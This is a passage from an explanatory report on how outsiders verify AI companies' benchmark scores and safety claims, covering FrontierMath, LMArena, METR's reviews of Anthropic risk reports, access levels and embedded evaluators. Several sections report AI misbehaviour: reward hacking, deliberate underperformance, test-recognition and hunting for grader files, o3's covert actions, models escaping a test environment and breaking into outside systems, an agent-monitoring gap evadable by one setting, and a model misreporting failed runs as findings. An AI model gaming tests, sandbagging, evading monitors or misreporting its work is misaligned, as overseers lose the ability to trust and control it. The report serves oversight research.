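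An outsider who uses a different method may get a different score without disproving the developer's. OpenAI's playbook separates three kinds of claim, each of which needs its own set-up. To compare two models fairly, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest harness a capable user could reasonably have. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out. So if a developer claims 74% under the best conditions and an outsider gets 70% with a plain harness, the claim may still be true.

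The playbook also lists five problems that can distort a score: contamination, broken tasks, refusals, shortcuts and deliberate underperformance. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. A model that takes a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, gets credit without doing the intended work. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. GPT-5.4's successes at first gave an estimate of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read through the successes and found that some came from reward hacking. Someone who reran the test and only counted the passes could have confirmed the higher number.

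Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its capabilities.

OpenAI, which has its own interest in how outsiders test its models, asks them to run the models at least once through Codex, its own coding harness. This is reasonable, because many customers will use the models this way, and a weak harness would hide dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Still, an outsider who used only the developer's preferred set-up would lose much of the benefit of being independent.

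### What a replication rule would fix

A replication rule would first require the company to identify the exact model version it tested, along with its reasoning setting and safeguards, and to keep that version available to evaluators for an agreed period. Otherwise, an outsider who gets a different score cannot know whether the company made a mistake or changed the model.

The company would also release its settings and transcripts, at least to the evaluator. Epoch's documentation for SWE-bench Verified shows how detailed such a release can be. It lists the prompt, the tools, the token limits and the excluded tasks. Epoch also states that it gives the model no internet access and deletes the later history of each project, where the model could otherwise find the human solution. Epoch numbers the versions of its test. When it upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly,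 so it retested key models and stopped showing the older results in its main graph.

An evaluator can use transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to look for shortcuts, refusals and crashes, and to make the question-by-question comparison. NAAIMES adds that evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would make it harder to keep adjusting the settings until the desired score appears and then report only the last attempt.

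Nobody can independently rerun a test without its questions, but some questions would have to stay secret because companies could train on published ones. One solution would be to write a large set, divide it at random, and publish half. Anyone could use the published half to reproduce the score, and only the evaluator would hold the other half. If a model scored 74% on 500 published questions and 60% on 500 secret ones, the gap would be almost five standard errors, and a likely explanation would be that the model had been trained on the published questions. The evaluator would have to replace the secret questions once they had leaked or been used too often.

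Both sides should agree before the test on how large a difference counts as disagreement. Epoch AI compared companies' GPQA scores for leading models with its own and found no statistically significant differences. This check is useful, but statistical significance would be a poor rule for deciding whether a result was reproduced, because a noisier test can leave larger errors statistically insignificant. Under such a rule, a company would be more likely to pass if the outsider ran only a few questions.

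It would be better to set a tolerance in advance, as proficiency testing does when it accepts cholesterol results within 10% of the target. Suppose the two sides agree to accept a difference of up to 3 points, and each runs the same test ten times. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their averages is about 1.3 points. An observed gap below 1.7 points would confirm the result, one above 4.3 would count against it, and anything in between would require more runs. The right tolerance depends on the decision. Three points may be unimportant to a customer choosing a coding assistant, but could matter a great deal if a model is 1 point below a danger threshold.

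Finally, a confirmed result should expire when the model changes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues this for findings by independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would judge whether AI systems meet set criteria. Each finding would apply only to the version, purpose and conditions that the evaluator examined. A company could not apply it to a whole family of models or to its brand, and would need a new assessment after changing the model or the software around it (the harness). Including the harness is sensible, given how much it can affect a score.

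Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive, because companies update their products often. A short set of questions after each update might show whether a full test is necessary, as long as the evaluator, not the company, decides what counts as a significant change.

### Blinded testing on the laboratory model

ADLM, the laboratory association, proposed to the FDA that medical AI undergo continuing, blinded external assessment similar to proficiency testing under CLIA. ADLM thought this could be particularly helpful for tools that adapt over time and for tools whose results would be too expensive to check regularly against patient outcomes. The assessment would supplement laboratories' own validation and monitoring.

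Under the proposal, an outside programme could, for example, test a sepsis model by sending the same records of past patients with known outcomes to every hospital that uses it. A hospital where the model missed unusually many cases would learn of the problem without running a large study of its own. To test whether the model gives early warning, the programme would have to end each record before doctors began to suspect sepsis.

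In July, NIST (2026) launched a similar programme for AI more broadly, called AI Technology Evaluation, to test models on data that their developers have not seen, in a closed environment that reduces the risk of contamination. It will use the same data and scoring for all participants. But participation is voluntary, and NIST announced only three initial tasks, all in image analysis. The programme does not yet check the coding scores and safety claims that companies publish when they release a frontier model.

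Blinded assessment would need some changes to work for general models. A laboratory test measures a particular substance, but people use a general model for thousands of purposes, so a programme would have to choose specific ones and report on each separately. Experts or objective tests should also set the correct answers. Proficiency testing often relies on agreement among laboratories for this, but AI models learn from much of the same data and may share the same mistakes.

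Test questions would also be harder to keep secret. A company can store any question that reaches its servers and use it to prepare for later rounds, which a laboratory can't do with a blood sample it has tested. The programme could use new questions in every round, forbid the company to keep them, or run the model on computers that the company does not control. The last option protects the questions best, but it may require the company to hand over a model worth billions of dollars.

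The number of questions is less of a problem. A laboratory may receive only five samples per round, while a model can answer hundreds of questions quickly. About 680 unrelated questions would measure a success rate of around 80% to within 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The programme could also submit them through ordinary customer accounts, making it harder for the company to give the test special treatment.

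This kind of test would suit claims about everyday performance, where the evaluator wants the model to behave as it does for customers. It would work much less well for claims about dangerous abilities, because an evaluator checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to try much harder than an ordinary user would. A laboratory, by contrast, must not take extra care with a proficiency sample.

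## What have outsiders found when they checked AI companies' claims?

Some published scores held up when outsiders checked them, but the released models could not match others. In the two best-known disputes, over OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, the company had tested a different version of the model from the one it released. Outsiders have also accepted the conclusion of a safety argument while judging its evidence too weak. Most published results come from only one source, so nobody knows how typical these cases are.

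### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its unreleased o3 model and announced that it had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had scored much above 2%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had reached this figure internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used an unusually large amount of computing power on each problem.

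OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published the results of its own test, in which the released model solved about 10% of the problems. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power, or different problems. The benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024, and Epoch used a later version with 290. The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later version kept all 180, o3 would still have scored 15.5% on it even if it had failed every added problem.

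The model had also changed. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released o3 for speed and practical use. ARC Prize, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, also reported that the public model was different. Customers could not reproduce the 25% score because OpenAI did not sell the version and settings that produced it.

OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which Epoch's test roughly confirmed, but most people remembered the higher one. Both figures may well have been accurate, though a customer who expected the product to solve a quarter of the problems would have been disappointed.

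### Who owned the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was keeping back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

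Epoch had also agreed not to disclose OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know the details. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch admitted that its contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

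OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. It had agreed not to, but only verbally, according to The Decoder. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the problems it was keeping back. Epoch's later result makes it less likely that the released model had memorised most of the solutions, because it should then have scored far more than 10%.

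The terms of OpenAI's deal with Epoch weakened the benchmark as a public check. A second evaluator could not repeat Epoch's test unless OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI could study problems and solutions that its competitors could not see. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how companies use AI evaluations, argues that this kind of deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, since Epoch kept the right to publish unfavourable results and did publish some about OpenAI, its funder.

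Epoch promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and tell contributors before they take part. It now also reviews benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge four others. OpenAI's o3 claim would have been much clearer if the company had also reported the cost of each success, as its own playbook now recommends.

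The score itself is now of mostly historical interest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

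P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. The ratings measure what voters like, which is not always the same as accuracy or usefulness.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the public version soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

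LMArena then added the public version of Llama 4 Maverick. According to Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Several of these models were already months old.

In reply, Meta denied cheating and said that it experimented with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers.

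Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Voters did prefer the experimental Maverick, but the result became misleading when readers applied it to another model with nearly the same name.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

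Later that April, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena as a whole. They found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to learn what voters ask and prefer.

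How much a company gains by choosing the best version depends on why the scores differ. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives their measured ratings a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest rating will be about two standard deviations, or 12 points, above the average. A 12-point lead means winning only 51.7% of votes, and it should fade as LMArena collects new votes on that version.

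But if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average and should beat an average version 55.7% of the time. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer that version, although it may not be better at anything else.

LMArena disputed the study, saying that it had tried to honour every company's testing requests and that a company was not at a disadvantage just because another chose to submit more versions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena's reply and the Cohere connection both matter, but neither addresses the complaint that readers could not see how many versions a company had tested before a score was published. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena limit private versions and stop companies from withdrawing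 scores.

After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena had already promised to update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". It last updated its Leaderboard Policy on May 27, 2025.

### How often do two sources disagree?

Disputes like these attract attention because something went wrong, so a comparison of many results would be a better guide. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) came closest to providing one. It collected about 102,000 results that companies, independent evaluators and leaderboards had published for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and looked for cases where more than one party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark.

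Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Among the remaining 1.8%, the parties' scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. The rate was much higher when they looked only at groups in which different organisations had reported the same measure: scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

Even the higher figure doesn't mean that half of companies' scores are wrong. The threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and two evaluators each test it on a separate set of 200 questions, their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points about a third of the time. Evaluators may also use different settings, as the previous section explained. Reuel and colleagues do not report whether the companies' scores tended to be higher than the independent ones, which would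 be the most useful thing to know.

They did find that outsiders documented their work better than developers did. In the 180 pairs for which both had reported results, outsiders supplied an average of only 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature setting, while developers supplied none. Results that came only from developers were also more common for benchmarks that test models as agents than for safety benchmarks (15.1% versus 0.8%), although a second test would be most useful for agents' scores.

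Some checks have supported the companies' claims, including Epoch's comparison of GPQA scores, described in the previous section. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, which is easier to reproduce than a long software task.

A more recent claim held up in part. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent model in the world and described it as leading in software engineering, among other fields. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra came first on this index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering part of the index. The software engineering claim is hard to check because it doesn't include a number, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that a close second is still "leading".

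### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Two models with nearly the same index score can perform very differently at a particular job. In November 2026 Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index.

Epoch staff grade each piece of work by hand against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. In the first round, in October, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. This means that their work met 65% of the criteria on average, not that the models completed 65% of the tasks. If a model scored 100% on a task, Epoch could hand that task over to it.

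In one task that it failed, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that only checked whether Astra had run the experiment and written up a result could easily have passed it.

The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks in the October round. If each counted equally, a complete failure on one task would lower a model's average by about 9 points. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is reasonable for tracking what models still can't do, but it makes the average lower than it would be for all of Epoch's work.

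*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), another outside test, ranked the same two models differently. It put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a model can be better at financial analysis and worse at Epoch's research. Neither disproves a company's published score. Together they suggest that buyers should look for results on work similar to their own, because independent evaluators also choose which tasks to test, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

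### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Claims of low risk need a different kind of check. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, from several kinds of evidence, that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed three of these arguments, using some unpublished material:

| Anthropic's argument | METR's conclusion | A main weakness METR found |
|---|---|---|
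| 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own | Agreed | A model might reason about harmful goals without writing it down |
| February 2026: the same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| February 2026: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees |

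The reviews also led companies to revise their reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the final version. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

In the second review, METR noted some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not caught in its own assessment, and suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

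### Sixteen answers about automated research

The third review shows most clearly that a conclusion can be right even when the evidence for it is weak. It covers the risk that AI could take over research and speed it up so much that people lose control of the results, or that it could automate research in a dangerous field. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low.

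Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its automated tests of autonomy because its models were scoring close to the maximum. So it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

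The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even 16 answers of "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. Checking only the worrying answers biases the result even if everyone is honest, because it can correct employees who overestimated the model but not those who underestimated it.

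The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that such judgements are unreliable, but because the programmers overestimated AI's usefulness, it doesn't show that Anthropic's employees underestimated it.

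Anthropic had also not explained in its argument why AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. It had focused on full automation too, although AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. METR gave the example of a model that writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results.

### What Anthropic agreed to correct

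Anthropic's report said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, dropping one significant and one minor issue.

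The correction would make the report more accurate but would not strengthen its evidence. The survey would still include too few people and use too coarse a scale, and METR still judged the evidence inadequate in its updated review.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without this outside evidence.

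That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it arrived after the release. It can show that Anthropic's decision turned out well, but not that the company had enough evidence when it decided. METR began its official review on March 6, 2026 and sent Anthropic both versions on April 27. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers in good faith. After the 2025 review, it said its methods would not work against a company trying to game the process. It has since examined risks inside four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but outsiders still do not automatically review Anthropic's own reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had the power to request an external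 review but had not done so.

### What a few cases can show about the rest

The Maverick dispute shows that a company could reach second place on a major leaderboard with a model the public could not download. But individual cases, including the FDA's 20 case studies of laboratory tests, can't show how common a problem is.

Selection probably biases these findings in both directions. Journalists are more likely to report a score that fell from 25% to 10% than one that an outsider reproduced, so the known cases may make companies look worse than they are. But outsiders can't easily check claims about unreleased models or confidential tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a company provides more, it can often influence what the evaluator examines and whether the findings are published. Companies that agree to a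 review may also be more careful than those that refuse.

The data from Reuel and colleagues include too few repeat checks to establish how often a second source would disagree with the first. If 7.2% of the 1.8% of pairs with more than one source disagree, the known disagreements amount to about 0.13% of all pairs. The share would rise to about 98% if a second source disagreed about every pair that now has only one. Neither extreme is believable, but the data alone can't rule out anything in between. Many of these results came from independent evaluators, so the rate for companies' own claims could be different.

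Checking a random sample of published scores would be far more informative than further disputes. If companies let an evaluator choose 60 of their published scores at random and rerun them all, and none turned out to be seriously wrong, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all their published scores were seriously wrong.

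## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can show that it does something, useful or dangerous. An evaluator needs deeper access to show that a model can't do something, or that it behaves just as well when nobody is testing it. Claims about how a company trains and monitors its models are hard to check from outside. In late 2026, after a few short visits by evaluators earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI set up longer arrangements for outsiders to work inside their offices, on quite different terms.

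### From queries to model internals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They describe three depths of access to the model:

- **Black-box access** lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.
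- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, and often the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** opens up the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, and allows freer changes to its training.

Black-box access can give an evaluator much more than a customer gets. A company can switch off its safety filters for the evaluator, or supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. Otherwise the evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

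| What the evaluator can use | Claims it can support | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The released product does a certain thing | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Black-box access before release | The model has a dangerous ability, or a safeguard fails against a given attack | The model lacks the ability, or has no hidden trigger |
| Grey-box access | Better estimates of rare behaviour and of the most the model can do | Whether the model hides something that its outputs don't show |
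| White-box access | Better evidence on hidden abilities and on whether the model recognises tests | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| The company's systems, records and staff | How training went and whether monitoring works | Anything the company keeps out of view |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the early argument that queries alone are not enough. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, contributed to the paper. The main reason it gives is that black-box tests, which rely on queries, show what a model does, but a rigorous audit should also look inside the model to learn why. Also, nobody can try every possible input, so a model may pass thousands of tests and still misbehave in response to a phrase that no tester thought of.

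Grey-box access can make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. The calculation covers only one exact wording, so it can miss the same answer in other words.

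Information and time matter as well. An evaluator who knows how the company ran its own tests can look for what those tests missed. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which leaves little time to read the records, write new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

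Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| Access level | Model and information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

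AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for companies. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits came mostly from models anyone can download. They would also let companies choose a level to suit their priorities. This is a weakness, because a company that expects bad results has a reason to choose a low level.

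### What the evaluator takes on trust

Access levels describe what a company hands over, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. That confidence depends on how much the auditor has to assume.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says is true; the audit mainly covers a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
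| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across the full range of systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Deep access doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator could inspect every activation in a model and still have to trust that it is the same model the company's staff use. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports likewise relied partly on trust.

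### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better during the test, which would make the evaluator's results misleadingly good. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports rates of evaluation awareness of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Some models searched their test computer for files with names like "grader.py".

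Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 to test whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When they removed o3's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that it concealed) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 behaves in real use as it did with the reasoning removed, the original test understated its rate of covert actions by nearly half.

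An evaluator who reads only a model's chain of thought will miss any awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic looked for this unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. It found unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with tests in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

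Apollo argues that evaluators should assume every model may recognise a black-box test. It wants them to have access to the model's raw chain of thought, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune it. If a company can make its model less aware of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

Apollo's case for deeper access is good but incomplete. Its clearest figures come from editing o3's written reasoning, which requires more access than ordinary queries but less than full white-box access. Probes can detect a pattern that merely accompanies tests rather than the model's recognition of a test. Apollo would also benefit from the access it argues for. Its most convincing demand is that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own testers. If Anthropic supports a safety claim with evidence from activations, an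 outsider who can't see activations can't verify that claim.

Better test design would also help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer, 2025) recommends using game theory to check whether a test would still be informative if the model understood its situation and chose its behaviour accordingly.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

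Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then, the company's staff may have been using it for some time. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

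Training can also hide a problem without fixing it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a model's tendency to pursue a hidden goal can increase during training and then stop being visible, if the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator with only the final version might miss the increase, which might be visible in versions saved during training.

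Some faults are in the systems around a model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. These systems monitored only activity they attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring by changing a single setting to make its activity look as if it came from somewhere else. Querying the model would not have exposed this fault. METR called some of the faults it found "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

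A company may change a model between an early test and its release, so evaluators need to test more than once. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best during training, and again after significant updates or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged "employee level" access on September 12. Companies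 also made a less specific promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators from METR started on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, under terms that let Anthropic require some redactions. Their permissions nearly match those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japan.

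OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give the terms of the assessments.

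| Company and evaluator | Team and period | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with ongoing access pledged | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk-assessment team |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
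| OpenAI and METR | A first phase on one training run | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who specialise in model internals | Model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

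OpenAI says that its assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

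NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. He notes that its announcement cited the White House Accord and left out Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to an outside check. OpenAI can fairly answer that this is only a first phase, and nobody can yet tell whether fuller access will follow.

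Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to what Amodei promised, but it has critics too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written in September before the METR team started, argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Bank supervisors, which Amodei cited as a precedent, have legal powers that banks can't cancel. A team of six can probably examine some of Anthropic's safety work closely, but it can't follow everything the company does.

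### Narrow access and broad claims

Limited access can be enough for a limited claim. METR may learn a good deal about one OpenAI training run from samples of its records, provided METR chooses the samples. But one of the four claims Apollo will assess covers everything the models have done inside the company. The claim is that, during internal use, the models have not attempted subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions.

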